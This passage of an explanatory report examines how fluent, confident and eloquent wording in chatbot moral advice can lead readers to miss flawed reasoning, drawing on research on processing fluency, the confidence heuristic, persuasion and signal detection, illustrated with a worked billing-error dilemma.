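# How fluent, confident and eloquent prose can hide flawed moral reasoning in AI answers

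## What it means to misjudge a moral argument

A moral argument gives reasons for a conclusion about what someone ought to do. When a person describes a dilemma to a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, the large language model behind it replies with a verdict and some reasons, and the person has to judge whether the reasons are good. They can misjudge the argument by rejecting it when it is sound or accepting it when it is flawed. Most of the worry about AI text concerns people accepting flawed arguments.

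Readers rarely check every premise of an argument. They also judge it by surface features, such as how easily it reads, how sure it sounds and how long it is. A surface feature that a reader treats as a sign of quality is called a cue. Using cues can be reasonable. Where careful thinkers tend to write clearly, clear writing is some evidence of careful thought. The strength of that evidence depends on the cue's validity, which is how well it separates sound arguments from unsound ones in the texts a reader encounters.

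### One answer in two versions

Take a clerk at an energy supplier. Last month a colleague typed the wrong tariff into the billing system, and several hundred households paid too much. He noticed, corrected the tariff, told the clerk and asked her to keep it between them. She asks a chatbot whether she should report him. A plain answer might run:

> I don't think you should report him. It was an honest mistake and he has fixed the tariff. Reporting him would get him into trouble and wouldn't prevent any more errors. I'd talk to him in private instead.

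And a polished one:

> This is clearly a question of proportion. Your colleague erred in good faith, and he has already put the tariff right. To report him now would bring him trouble and spare no one a future error. Without doubt, the wiser course is a private word with him, candid in substance and kind in tone.

Both versions give the same reasons and have the same flaw. They leave out the households, who have already paid and will probably get their money back only if somebody tells the company.

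The polished version adds cues. Its balanced clauses give readers a feeling of ease in reading or understanding, which psychologists call processing fluency. "Clearly" and "without doubt" signal confidence, and *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used wording of this kind to make a model's moral reasoning sound certain. Taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge is called the confidence heuristic. Eloquent phrases like "candid in substance and kind in tone" are pleasant to read but give the clerk no further reason to keep quiet. The cues have no validity for comparing these two texts, because the reasoning in both is the same.

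### Right, well supported, persuasive, well liked

The chatbot could be right that the clerk needn't report him even if its argument doesn't support that verdict. If the company audits its tariffs every quarter and refunds overcharges automatically, keeping quiet might be fine, and the chatbot would be right by luck. Its reasoning would be no better, because it doesn't mention refunds. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) uses two terms from earlier work for this distinction. Moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence means producing them on the basis of the considerations that matter morally.

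Whether an argument persuades depends partly on its readers, so it can be persuasive without being sound. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which either a language model or another person argued for an answer, which was sometimes true and sometimes false. True answers had the clearest advantage over false ones when the persuader was human. Participants judged the models more persuasive, likeable and reliable than the human advisers. The experimenters could check the answers to their questions, but a moral dilemma usually has no answer key, so a reader persuaded by a bad argument is less likely to find out.

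Rating an argument highly is slightly different from being persuaded by it, and neither shows whether a reader noticed a flaw. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), researchers had a language model reframe arguments emotionally and then asked people to find fallacies in them. People's accuracy at telling whether an argument contained a fallacy fell by 5.5% in relative terms. On the harder task of naming the type of fallacy, their F1 score, which combines how many cases they catch with how often their labels are correct, fell by 14.5%. Yet they rated the emotional versions only slightly more convincing than the originals, so a study that measured only convincingness would have found little effect. The two measures are somewhat related, since people found arguments more convincing when they detected no fallacy in them.

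### Flaws that do not depend on a moral theory

People disagree about whether consequences, duties or something else decides what is right, which might seem to make "flawed moral reasoning" a matter of taste. Henselmans and colleagues get around this with criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable (reasonable to believe), relevant (they bear on the conclusion) and together give adequate grounds for it. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the welfare they produce, can pass this test, and so can someone who reasons from duties. In the billing case, a reader could find four kinds of flaw without choosing between them:

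- A false premise. The answer rests on the colleague having fixed the tariff, and he has not.
- A contradiction. The answer affirms that customers have a right to know about errors on their bills, then recommends that nobody tell them.
- An invalid step. The mistake was honest, therefore the company owes nobody anything. Honesty bears on how much to blame the colleague and has no bearing on the debt.
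- An omission. The answer leaves out a premise, a step or an affected party that the conclusion needs. Both versions above have this flaw.

Omission is the hardest of these to identify, because every argument leaves something unsaid. Park and colleagues allow that readers may take a missing step as too obvious to mention. A reasonable test is whether adding what is missing would cast doubt on the conclusion, judged by standards the argument already relies on. The chatbot's answer treats trouble for the colleague as a reason against reporting, so by the same standard, money lost by several hundred households is a reason in favour. The test will not settle every case. For example, someone who objects that advice about buying meat leaves out the animals is assuming that animals count, which takes a side in moral theory.

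Language models seem especially prone to giving insufficient grounds for their conclusions. Henselmans and colleagues gave nine models 200 ambiguous dilemmas, then asked each model the critical questions that apply to the type of argument it had made. For an argument from consequences, one such question is whether it has missed any. Two language models scored the replies and agreed on whether a reply had failed in 89.6% of cases; people settled the rest. Relevance failures stayed below 0.5% for every model, and few replies rested on unacceptable claims. In most failures, the premises were reasonable and relevant but not enough to support the conclusion, as in the billing answer. Two of the nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for about two thirds of all failures, so the overall failure rate is a poor guide to models in general. The concentration of failures on grounds is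 the more useful finding. Replies with the weakest grounds were about as long as those with the strongest, with medians of 738 and 767 words.

### Two routes to persuasion

The elaboration likelihood model offers one explanation of why a reader might accept the billing answer without thinking of the households. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed this theory of persuasion from the late 1970s. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments. People can be persuaded by a central route, where they weigh the arguments, or by a peripheral route, where they rely on cues such as the author's credentials or the number of people who already agree. The central route takes both motivation and ability, and people who lack either fall back on cues.

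Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this on 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a recording arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Half believed the exam might start the next year and apply to them, and half believed it was ten years away. The recording gave either eight strong arguments, based on statistics and data, or eight weak ones, based on quotations, opinion and examples. Both versions were the same length. Some students were told the recording was based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor, and others that it was based on a report by a local high school class.

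Students who might have to sit the exam based their attitudes on the arguments. On a standardised attitude scale, strong arguments left them at about +0.6 whoever the source was, and weak ones at −0.38 or −0.58. The source mattered more to students with nothing at stake, and a weak case from the Carnegie Commission (0.25) persuaded them nearly as much as a strong one (0.40). When asked, students could tell the difference, rating the strong arguments 8.9 out of 11 for quality and the weak ones 4.5, averaged over everyone. But the strong arguments produced significantly more agreement only among students with a stake in the outcome. The cue in this experiment was the source's reputation, so applying the result to fluent or confident wording is an inference that needs separate evidence.

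The model has a more awkward problem for anyone who hopes that motivated readers will catch flaws. Petty and Cacioppo define a strong argument as one that prompts mostly favourable thoughts when people think about it. Daniel O'Keefe objected that this makes their central finding close to true by definition. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* (2002) describes his objection and checks the arguments against an independent standard. Two judges put a fixed set of critical questions to eighteen of Petty and Cacioppo's arguments. The strong arguments were also better by this standard, with about 3% of the answers unfavourable, against 25% for the weak ones.

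Ordinary readers, though, may have been responding to only part of that difference. Areni and Lutz had already argued in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* that the materials mix how likely the claimed result is with how desirable it is. Their participants noticed a difference in desirability but not in likelihood. The 2002 analysis found that the weak arguments were worse on likelihood too, and concluded that the participants had missed this. People can therefore attend to an argument and still mostly judge whether they like the result it claims. The clerk has every motive to think hard about her colleague, but she may well like the idea of not reporting him, and thinking hard about the reasons on the screen will not necessarily remind her of the households they leave out.

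### Seeing less, or objecting less

If polished prose makes readers report fewer flaws, they may be worse at seeing the flaws, or they may see them just as well but be more reluctant to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint sounds and lights, distinguishes between these possibilities.

Researchers show readers a mix of flawed and sound answers (several teams have done so by planting flaws in AI reasoning) and ask of each whether it contains a flaw. A hit is a flawed answer that the reader reports as flawed. A false alarm is a sound answer that the reader reports as flawed. Call the proportions H and F. The formulas that Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out are

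d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations: 0.50 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about +1, and 0.16 about −1. Each answer gives the reader some feeling that something is off, and the reader objects when that feeling passes a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average feeling for flawed answers and the average for sound ones. At zero the reader cannot tell them apart. The response threshold, c, shows where the reader draws the line. It is positive for someone slow to object and negative for someone quick to.

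With invented numbers, say that readers of plain answers flag 84% of the flawed ones and 16% of the sound ones. That gives d′ = 0.99 + 0.99, or about 2, and c = 0. Polish then brings the hit rate down to 69%. What this means depends on the false alarms:

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Polish lowers sensitivity | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
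| Polish raises the threshold | 0.69 | 0.07 | 1.97 | 0.49 |

In both polished rows, readers miss the same number of flaws. When their threshold for objecting has risen, they can still tell good answers from bad nearly as well as before, so it may be enough to tell them that flaws are common or that a false alarm does little harm. When their sensitivity has fallen, the same encouragement leads them to catch more flaws but also to object to more sound answers. Those readers need help seeing the flaw itself, such as a prompt to list everyone the decision affects.

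Stanislaw and Todorov give cases where it mattered whether people's ability or their threshold had changed. Instructions to juries about reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict, but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. Factory inspectors find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold has moved, and the remedies based on this explanation would have failed if the cause had been their eyesight. Accuracy depends on both ability and threshold, so the 5.5% fall under emotional framing does not by itself show that people became worse at recognising fallacies. The measure of ability, d′, is unaffected by the threshold if the feelings that flawed and sound answers produce both follow normal curves of equal spread, and yes-or-no answers alone cannot show whether they do.

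### What a reviewer can correct

AI companies train chatbots partly on human judgments. People rate or rewrite answers, and training moves the model toward what they preferred. On moral questions, these reviewers have a well-written text to judge and no answer key. Often they can't see the reasoning that preceded the text. GPT-5.4, for example, returns its reasoning only in encrypted form. Henselmans and colleagues had both the reasoning and the finished justification for eight models, and for all eight the justification stood up to questioning slightly less well than the reasoning.

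Park and colleagues found that people who missed a flaw in a model's moral reasoning agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who had read reasoning without a flaw. They observed who missed the flaws rather than assigning people to miss them, so they do not claim that missing a flaw causes the trust. That hardly matters for correcting the model. A reviewer who does not think of the households gives the billing answer the same mark as a sound answer, and the company that trains on that mark cannot tell the two apart.

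## Ease of reading as a sign of truth and of moral acceptability

The clerk may find the polished answer easier to read than the plain one. That ease comes from the wording and is not evidence about the households, yet in dozens of experiments people have treated this kind of ease as a sign that a statement is true. Most of those experiments used statements of fact, such as which country a city is in, so applying their results to a chatbot's advice about a colleague requires several further assumptions.

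### How ease turns into belief

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, list three kinds of cause that make a text easy to process. The first is repetition, since people process a statement more efficiently if they have met it before. The second is familiar structure. For example, people who have studied strings of letters that follow hidden rules later identify new strings faster if those follow the same rules. The third kind consists of features of the text itself, including contrast with the background, rhyme, coherence and a predictable ending. "The hikers got lost when they lost the trail" is easier to read than "He helped the company build a new trail", because its opening leads the reader to expect the last word.

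The reader then has to notice the ease. People process a great deal quickly without noticing, and Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman (2024) argue in *Fluency, prediction and motivation* that people notice ease mainly when it surprises them. A 1998 experiment by Whittlesea and Williams shows why surprise might matter. Participants read real words, made-up words that are easy to pronounce (HENSION) and made-up words that are not (STOFWUS), and were later asked which words on a new list they had seen before. Real words were the easiest to process, but the pronounceable made-up words produced the most false memories. People expect to read real words easily, but ease with a strange word is surprising, and participants seem to have explained it by assuming they had seen the word earlier.

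*Is it all about the feeling?* (Stump, Rummel and Voss, 2021) cites work in which repeated statements seemed truer only when the experimenters mixed them with new ones. If this carries over to chatbots, polish should most influence someone who reads a smooth answer next to a clumsy one, such as a reviewer comparing two drafts. It may have less influence on someone who reads only smooth answers, because they may stop noticing the polish.

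For ease of reading to make a statement seem true, the reader must also fail to notice where the ease came from. People seem poor at identifying its source, and Reber and Unkelbach conclude that high contrast, rhyme and repetition all have basically the same effect on judgments of truth. People rely on a feeling less when they have another explanation for it. For example, they usually take a familiar city name as a sign of a large population, but they make an allowance for Chernobyl because they know why they have heard of it. Stump and colleagues tested this by giving one group of participants a false explanation, telling them that hidden images between the statements might be affecting their mood. Repetition then did less to make statements seem true, presumably because these participants attributed some of the pleasant feeling of familiarity to the images.

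How people interpret ease depends partly on the question they are asked. In different experiments, ease has raised people's judgments of fame, truth, trustworthiness and beauty, and lowered their judgments of risk. The interpretation also depends on their beliefs. In one experiment, participants who thought that most of the familiar statements were false took familiarity as a sign of falsehood. So the link between ease and truth is an interpretation, and people can in principle be persuaded to drop it.

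### Cities, trivia and rhymes

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested the effect of legibility with 229 undergraduates and 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white screen in colours that were easy to see (blue and red) or somewhat harder (green, yellow and light blue). Participants judged the harder-to-see statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often. Colour has no bearing on where a city is, and nobody had seen the statements earlier in the experiment, so legibility alone seems to have made participants more likely to judge a statement true.

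The effect of Reber and Schwarz's colours was small. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, put it at a Cohen's d of 0.13, meaning the two averages differed by 0.13 standard deviations. For repetition, they cite Dechêne and colleagues' meta-analysis of 70 studies, which found a medium-sized effect of 0.49. The sizes vary a lot, though. Another researcher found colour effects between 1.09 and 1.65 in an experiment that first trained participants with feedback.

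In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino read people forty statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false ("The People's Republic of China was founded in 1947"). Participants rated each from 1, definitely false, to 7, definitely true. In a later session they heard forty statements, twenty of them repeats, and rated the repeats as more probably true than the new ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. It can persist even when people are warned that a source is unreliable. Begg and colleagues had a man read half the statements and a woman the other half, and told participants that everything one of them said was false. Participants later still judged statements from that voice true more often than statements they had never heard, apparently because the statements felt familiar but they had forgotten who said them.

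Rhyme is the closest parallel to the difference between the two versions of the billing answer, because it changes the wording and leaves the content nearly the same. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) compared rhyming aphorisms with versions that did not rhyme, such as "Birds of a feather flock together" and "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". Reber and Unkelbach report that people were more likely to see an aphorism as true when it rhymed. However, an aphorism is a single claim without reasons, so people could judge it without following an argument.

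In all three kinds of experiment, participants judged claims that they mostly could not check, which limits what the results can show about flaws. In one study that Reber and Unkelbach describe, 71 students judged 120 difficult statements, half of which were false. They called the repeated ones true 58.7% of the time, and whether a statement was true made no difference to their answers. When people cannot tell true statements from false ones, ease of reading cannot reduce their sensitivity to the difference. It can only make them readier to say "true", which is a shift in threshold.

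The clerk's case differs because she could think of the households if she tried. Ease might make her slower to object to the answer, or it might stop her from looking for anything wrong with it. Stump and colleagues assume that ease makes people both readier to accept a statement and surer of their judgment, and that this confidence could keep them from seeking more information. If so, ease would lower sensitivity as well as raise the threshold. Asking people whether they believe a sentence about Osorno can't test whether this happens.

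### Familiar, learned or merely pleasant

Researchers disagree about why statements that are easy to read seem true. One explanation is that readers mistake ease for familiarity, and people tend to believe what is familiar. This fits a finding from the late 1970s that people rate statements as truer when they think they have come across them before, whether or not they have.

Another explanation is that people learn from experience to associate ease with truth, because true statements are usually easier to process. Unkelbach tried to reverse this association by giving participants easy true-or-false questions, such as whether Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher, with feedback on each answer. For one group, every false statement appeared in a high-contrast colour and every true one in a low-contrast colour. Afterwards, this group judged difficult statements more likely to be true when they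 were hard to see. They also became more inclined to believe new statements than repeated ones, although the training had not involved repetition.

Silva and colleagues varied colour and repetition together and found that participants who had learned to distrust statements in easy-to-read colours did not go on to distrust repeated ones. Training people on repetition also worked less well than training them on colour, perhaps because a few minutes in a laboratory cannot undo a lifetime of hearing true statements more often than false ones.

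These results give some grounds for optimism about AI text, since people can learn to treat ease of reading as a bad sign. But they learned this by being told after every answer whether they were right, and someone who asks a chatbot about a dilemma gets no such feedback.

A third explanation is that people find ease mildly pleasant, and the pleasure may affect how they judge whatever is in front of them. Electrodes on the face pick up slightly more activity in the smiling muscle when people read words that belong together than when they read words that don't. In one of Stump and colleagues' experiments, flashing a sad face for 17 milliseconds after a statement reduced the effect of repetition, but only for statements that participants had first read a week earlier. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports evidence against this explanation, because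 repetition should not make a statement seem more fake if it simply makes people feel well disposed to it. Its results fit better with the idea that people learn from their surroundings what familiarity goes with, which can be more than one thing.

Which explanation is right affects whether a warning would help readers of AI advice. If they mistake ease of reading for familiarity, telling them that the ease comes from the wording ought to help, but if they like an answer because it is pleasant to read, they may still like it after the warning.

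### When ease is a good guide

Psychologists have often treated the use of ease as a mistake. Reber and Unkelbach defend it. Their standard comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields true beliefs often enough. They set "often enough" at better than chance, and ask how likely a statement is to be true, given that it feels easy. Bayes' theorem gives

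p(true | easy) = p(easy | true) × p(true) / [p(easy | true) × p(true) + p(easy | false) × p(false)]

Here p(true) is the share of true statements among those the person has met before. For simplicity, they assume that meeting a statement makes it easier to process by the same amount whether it is true or false. The two p(easy) terms then cancel, so p(true | easy) equals p(true). If more than half the statements someone has met are true, more than half of those that feel easy are true as well.

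In their example, 90% of the statements a person has met are true, and the person calls easy statements true 60% of the time, in line with the experiment on 71 students. The share of correct judgments is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%. It would be 60% if all the statements were true and 40% if all were false. They have little direct evidence about how many of the statements people meet are true. They cite a comparison of Wikipedia with a professionally maintained cancer database, which found fewer than 2% inaccuracies in either, and the general expectation that speakers say what they believe.

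The defence is weaker than it looks for deciding which of two answers to trust. In the simplified version, ease does not distinguish true statements from false ones. The result depends entirely on the assumption that most statements are true, and a person who ignored ease and believed everything would be right 90% of the time. Ease only marks a statement as belonging to the set a person has met, and in this report's terms it has no validity within that set. Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge this restriction and describe a reviewer's calculation that shows how much depends on it. If the set includes every possible statement, and only one in a thousand is true, an easy statement has about a one in four chance of being true, even when true statements are far more likely than false ones to feel easy.

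Ease of processing is a valid sign of truth only if true statements are easier to process than false ones. Reber and Unkelbach think they probably are. There is one correct figure for the height of the Great Pyramid and any number of wrong ones, so people should run into the correct one more often than any particular wrong one. True statements also fit together, which makes them easier to process.

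The same formula applies to arguments. In an example with invented figures, half of the arguments someone reads are sound, and 80% of the sound ones read easily, compared with 40% of the flawed ones. An argument that reads easily then has a 67% chance of being sound (0.40 / 0.60), so ease is some evidence of soundness. If 80% of the flawed ones read easily as well, the chance falls to 50%, the same as before reading the argument. A writer who can make any argument read easily, as a language model may be able to, puts the reader in the second case.

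Reber and Unkelbach say their assumption fails in advertising and political campaigns, because people there repeat falsehoods on purpose. Knowing that a source is unreliable protects people only partly, since they may forget the source before they forget the claim.

### From facts to right and wrong

Ease is even harder to defend as a guide where there is no outside fact to check. Reber and Unkelbach's example is the statement that monarchy is a good form of government. People who live in monarchies may be more likely to endorse it, possibly in part because they have heard it all their lives and find it easy to process, while the alternatives are new and difficult. Reber and Unkelbach hypothesize that people learn from facts that ease goes with truth, then apply the same rule to common opinions, where nothing corrects them. The hypothesis has some support, since Silva and colleagues note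 that repetition makes personal opinions more believable as well as trivia.

"Don't get a colleague into trouble over an honest mistake" is an opinion of this kind. The clerk has probably heard versions of it since she was told at school not to tell tales. An answer that recommends speaking to the colleague privately is therefore already easy for her to process, and smooth phrasing makes it a little easier. Reber and Unkelbach suggest that a statement might feel familiar just because it resembles one the reader has met before, but they add that nobody had properly tested whether this affects judgments of truth.

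Ease of reading could also change how the act itself looks, apart from any claim about it. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* (Okuhara, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments that found a similar effect. People who read exercise instructions in a clear font expected the exercise to take less time, and were more willing to make it part of their routine, than people who read the same instructions in an ornate font. People also judged food additives and fairground rides to be riskier when their names were hard to pronounce. The clerk might similarly find a private word simple and harmless because the sentence recommending it is simple to read. But someone can find an act easy and safe and still think it is wrong.

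People who repeatedly read about the same misdeed may judge it less harshly because their anger has worn off, rather than because the description has become easier to read. An experiment that varies only the number of readings cannot separate these explanations. Varying the font or phrasing on a first reading would separate them better, because readers have not had a chance to get used to the misdeed.

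There is less evidence on how ease of reading affects judgments of arguments, which is the question here. Among the 30 experiments that Okuhara and colleagues tabulate, the closest match used application essays. Readers rated the essays less favourably when the words and sentences were complex or the print was hard to read, and the measures included how intelligent they thought the author was. Those ratings reflect a judgment of the reasoning as a whole and of the person behind it, but none of the 30 experiments asked readers whether a conclusion followed from the reasons given. They measured outcomes such as perceived truth, liking, safety, price, trust and willingness to buy.

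Two of the studies in the review also suggest that ease of reading may not always help a bad argument. Rennekamp rewrote a company's financial disclosure in a more readable and a less readable version, varying features such as sentence length and the simplicity of the terms. Readers trusted the readable version more, but they also reacted more strongly to its content, more favourably to good news and more unfavourably to bad. In the other study, readers of more readable reports understood the firm's performance better. A clear argument for something repugnant might therefore seem more repugnant, and a gap in a clear argument might be easier to find because readers spend less effort working out what the argument means.

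Whether that helps probably depends on the kind of flaw. Incoherent material is harder to process, even when people are not aware of the incoherence, so a contradiction may cause a slight difficulty in reading that prompts people to look again. Smoother wording could hide this difficulty. An omission doesn't cause it at all, because the missing consideration isn't there to be read. Reber and Unkelbach's defence applies to the clerk's belief in each sentence of the billing answer, but not to her belief that the sentences are enough.

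Yoo and colleagues propose that a preference for a particular conclusion can override the effect of ease, or change how people value ease. They write mainly about art, and one of their examples is a communist who comes to like a skilful painting because it shows communism in a good light. Similarly, if the clerk already likes the idea of keeping quiet, she may accept an awkwardly written answer as happily as an elegant one. An experiment on moral advice would need to include people who dislike the verdict as well as people who welcome it. Otherwise, researchers could easily attribute agreement to the prose when people already agreed before reading it.

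### Clear prose from a chatbot

One experiment with AI text gives a reason to doubt that people always believe clearer writing more. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) showed 606 people short encyclopaedia-style texts about the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. Each topic had two versions of about the same length, the opening of its Wikipedia article and a text written by ChatGPT. Every participant read two texts of each kind, laid out like ChatGPT, like Wikipedia or as plain text. They rated the ChatGPT texts as clearer and more engaging, but not as more competent or trustworthy. The layout made no difference to credibility either.

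If clearer text always seemed truer, participants should have believed the ChatGPT versions more. They read both kinds of text, so they had the contrast that effects of ease seem to need. The result may still be compatible with the experiments on colour and rhyme. An encyclopaedia entry on Canada may be so believable that clarity can add little, and the comprehension questions probably made people read more carefully than usual. A rating of clarity is also a considered opinion about a text, while those experiments relied on a feeling whose source people had not identified. A reader who consciously thinks "this is well written" may already have attributed the ease to the writing, and so not take it as a sign of truth.

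The experiment could not show whether clear writing hides mistakes, because the researchers had checked the ChatGPT texts and found no major ones. *Can you imagine?* (Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg, 2025) reports an online experiment on how people respond when a customer-service chatbot makes things up. The made-up information lowered people's satisfaction, but less so when the chatbot seemed more human. Seeming human is only loosely related to being easy to read, and the experiment measured satisfaction with the service. Customers can be satisfied with a helpful-sounding chatbot even when they know it got a fact wrong.

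## Confidence as a sign of knowledge

In the polished answer, the clerk reads that her question is "clearly" one of proportion and that a private word is "without doubt" the wiser course. If those words came from a friend who had worked in billing for twenty years and admitted when he wasn't sure, she would have good reason to give them weight. They would mean much less from someone who says "without doubt" about everything. The value of confidence as a sign of knowledge depends on the speaker's habits, which listeners often know little about.

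### Why it makes sense to follow the more confident person

Thomas and McFadyen first proposed the confidence heuristic using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) explains it with the example of two friends choosing a restaurant. Ava's sister has eaten at both places and found one much better, while Ben knows nothing about either. Ava will probably sound surer than Ben, and it makes sense for him to go along with her even if she never mentions her sister.

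The reasoning assumes that people sound confident in proportion to the strength of their evidence, and that listeners are persuaded in proportion to how confident a speaker sounds. Suppose two friends disagree about which of two routes is quicker, having formed their views separately. She says she is 90% sure and he says he is 60% sure. If people who say 90% are right nine times in ten, and people who say 60% are right six times in ten, the chance that she is right, given that they disagree, is

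0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.86

But if she says 90% about everything and is right only half the time, the same calculation gives 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40, so a listener would do better to follow the hesitant friend.

The two people also need to want the same thing. A used-car dealer who promises that a car is good for another five years may know more than the customer, but he wants to sell the car, so the customer has reason to discount his confidence.

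Pulford and colleagues tested the heuristic on pairs of students who earned money by agreeing. In the first experiment, 56 students tried to identify a suspect among nine photographs. One member of each pair had a good police-style composite picture, which closely resembled one of the nine, and the other had a poor one, which resembled none of them. They could talk for two minutes but not see each other's picture. Each earned 40p if they agreed on the right face, 20p if they agreed on a wrong one and nothing if they disagreed. Students with the good picture reported more confidence (70 out of 100, against 57). Pairs agreed on the right face in 61% of trials and on a wrong one in 32%. In a pilot study, people working alone from the poor pictures picked the right face only 7% of the time.

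A second experiment used simple shapes instead of faces, and pairs had to say which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. The better-informed student prevailed in 86% of trials and the other in 8%. Pulford and colleagues think people rely on confidence more when they cannot easily put their reasons into words. Students could argue about ears and eyebrows, but had little to say about the sizes of shapes. The face task was also harder, which could account for some of the difference. If Pulford and colleagues are right, confidence should have less influence on a moral question, where people can give reasons, provided the listener examines those reasons.

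In a third experiment, some pairs talked face to face and others used instant messages. The better-informed student prevailed just as often by message, so the heuristic seems to work without a firm voice or a steady gaze. Better-informed students were also first to suggest an answer in 73% of trials, and students who were more often first to suggest an answer also persuaded their partners more often, whether their evidence was strong or weak. A chatbot nearly always suggests an answer first, because the user has asked it for one. The parallel is imperfect, though, because these students had looked at their own evidence before they heard their partner's view. Pulford and colleagues cite other research in which people who received advice before forming their own judgment tended to move away from that advice.

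These experiments varied the students' evidence, and confidence rose along with it. A student with a good picture could also describe it better, so the results don't show the effect of confidence alone. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, came closer to isolating that effect. In three experiments, college students assessed two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One was moderate and reasonably well calibrated, meaning that his stated chances roughly matched how often he was right. The other was overconfident. In all three, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also thought he knew more, and in the third experiment his confidence affected how many of his predictions they believed had been correct. Yet an adviser who gives a stock a 95% chance of rising and one who gives it 70%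 are both predicting that it will rise, so either both are right or both are wrong.

### When listeners find out

People lose trust in a confident speaker who proves to be wrong. In 2007, Tenney and colleagues gave participants hypothetical eyewitness testimony and found that an error damaged the credibility of a confident witness far more than that of a hesitant one. They argue that people assume a speaker's confidence matches how accurate the speaker is until they see evidence against it.

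Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested this with a task that had a definite answer. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received an estimate from a fictional adviser, and could then revise their guess. More accurate guesses improved their chance of winning $100. Confident advisers were on average 95% sure of their estimates and hesitant ones 30%. In each group, half of the advisers were right five times in a row and the other half were wrong five times in a row.

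In the first study, 184 participants guessed people's weights and learned the real weight right after each guess. They rated their advisers' credibility on a five-point scale. Confidence made accurate advisers more credible (4.00, compared with 3.67 for hesitant ones) but made inaccurate advisers less credible (2.23, compared with 2.84).

The second study varied whether its 377 participants could find out how good the advice was. Some learned after every photograph, some never learned, and some could give up one lottery ticket each time to find out. Sah and colleagues measured persuasion by how far participants moved from their first guess toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. A score of 0 means a participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

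| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

With free feedback, how far people moved depended on the adviser's accuracy (0.82 for accurate advisers, 0.53 for inaccurate ones), and the difference between confident and hesitant advisers was small enough to be chance. Without feedback, it depended heavily on the adviser's confidence and not on accuracy.

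The paid feedback is the most relevant to someone asking for advice, since she can usually check the advice with some effort. About 44% of participants bought feedback at least once, but overall they bought it only about 22% of the times they could. Of those with a hesitant adviser, 53% bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. So confidence made people less likely to check the advice as well as more likely to follow it. Whether the adviser was right had no effect on how often they checked.

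Participants who never paid moved twice as far for a confident adviser as for a hesitant one (0.83 against 0.42), while those who paid moved equally far for both. Participants chose whether to pay, so this may partly reflect differences between people who check and people who don't. Those who never paid also rated their advisers as less credible than paying participants did, so people can apparently be swayed by an adviser's confidence even when they don't find him very credible.

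### Why moral questions seldom supply the correction

The clerk would lose trust in a confident adviser only if she discovered that the advice was bad. If she keeps quiet, her colleague will probably be grateful and nothing else will happen at work. The households that paid too much may never find out, and so may never complain. The office would look the same to her whether or not her silence was wrong.

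Even a visible outcome would be weaker evidence about a moral judgment than about an estimate of a weight or a stock price. If the company finds the error and refunds everyone, the clerk learns that the households ended up fine, but not that it was acceptable to ignore them when she made her decision. If her colleague is sacked after she reports him, she has reason to regret the result, but perhaps not to think she should have stayed silent. People who disagree about the right thing to do often also disagree about which outcomes would be evidence against a choice.

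The confidence heuristic requires speakers to be surer when they know more, and they need to learn from their errors for that to stay true. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that a lot of practice with immediate and unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that life rarely provides such practice. Police officers, for example, grow more confident with experience that they can tell when someone is lying. Someone who has given moral advice for thirty years may have become very sure of it in the same way.

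The clerk may still get some feedback. She may find that the tariff was never corrected, which would show that one of the answer's premises was false. Or a friend may ask what happened to the customers' money. That question doesn't show which verdict is right, but it exposes the gap in the argument, and that should lower her opinion of an adviser who was "without doubt". However, she has to consult the friend first, and the lottery-ticket result suggests that a confident answer would make her less likely to do so.

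### Whether people simply dislike uncertainty

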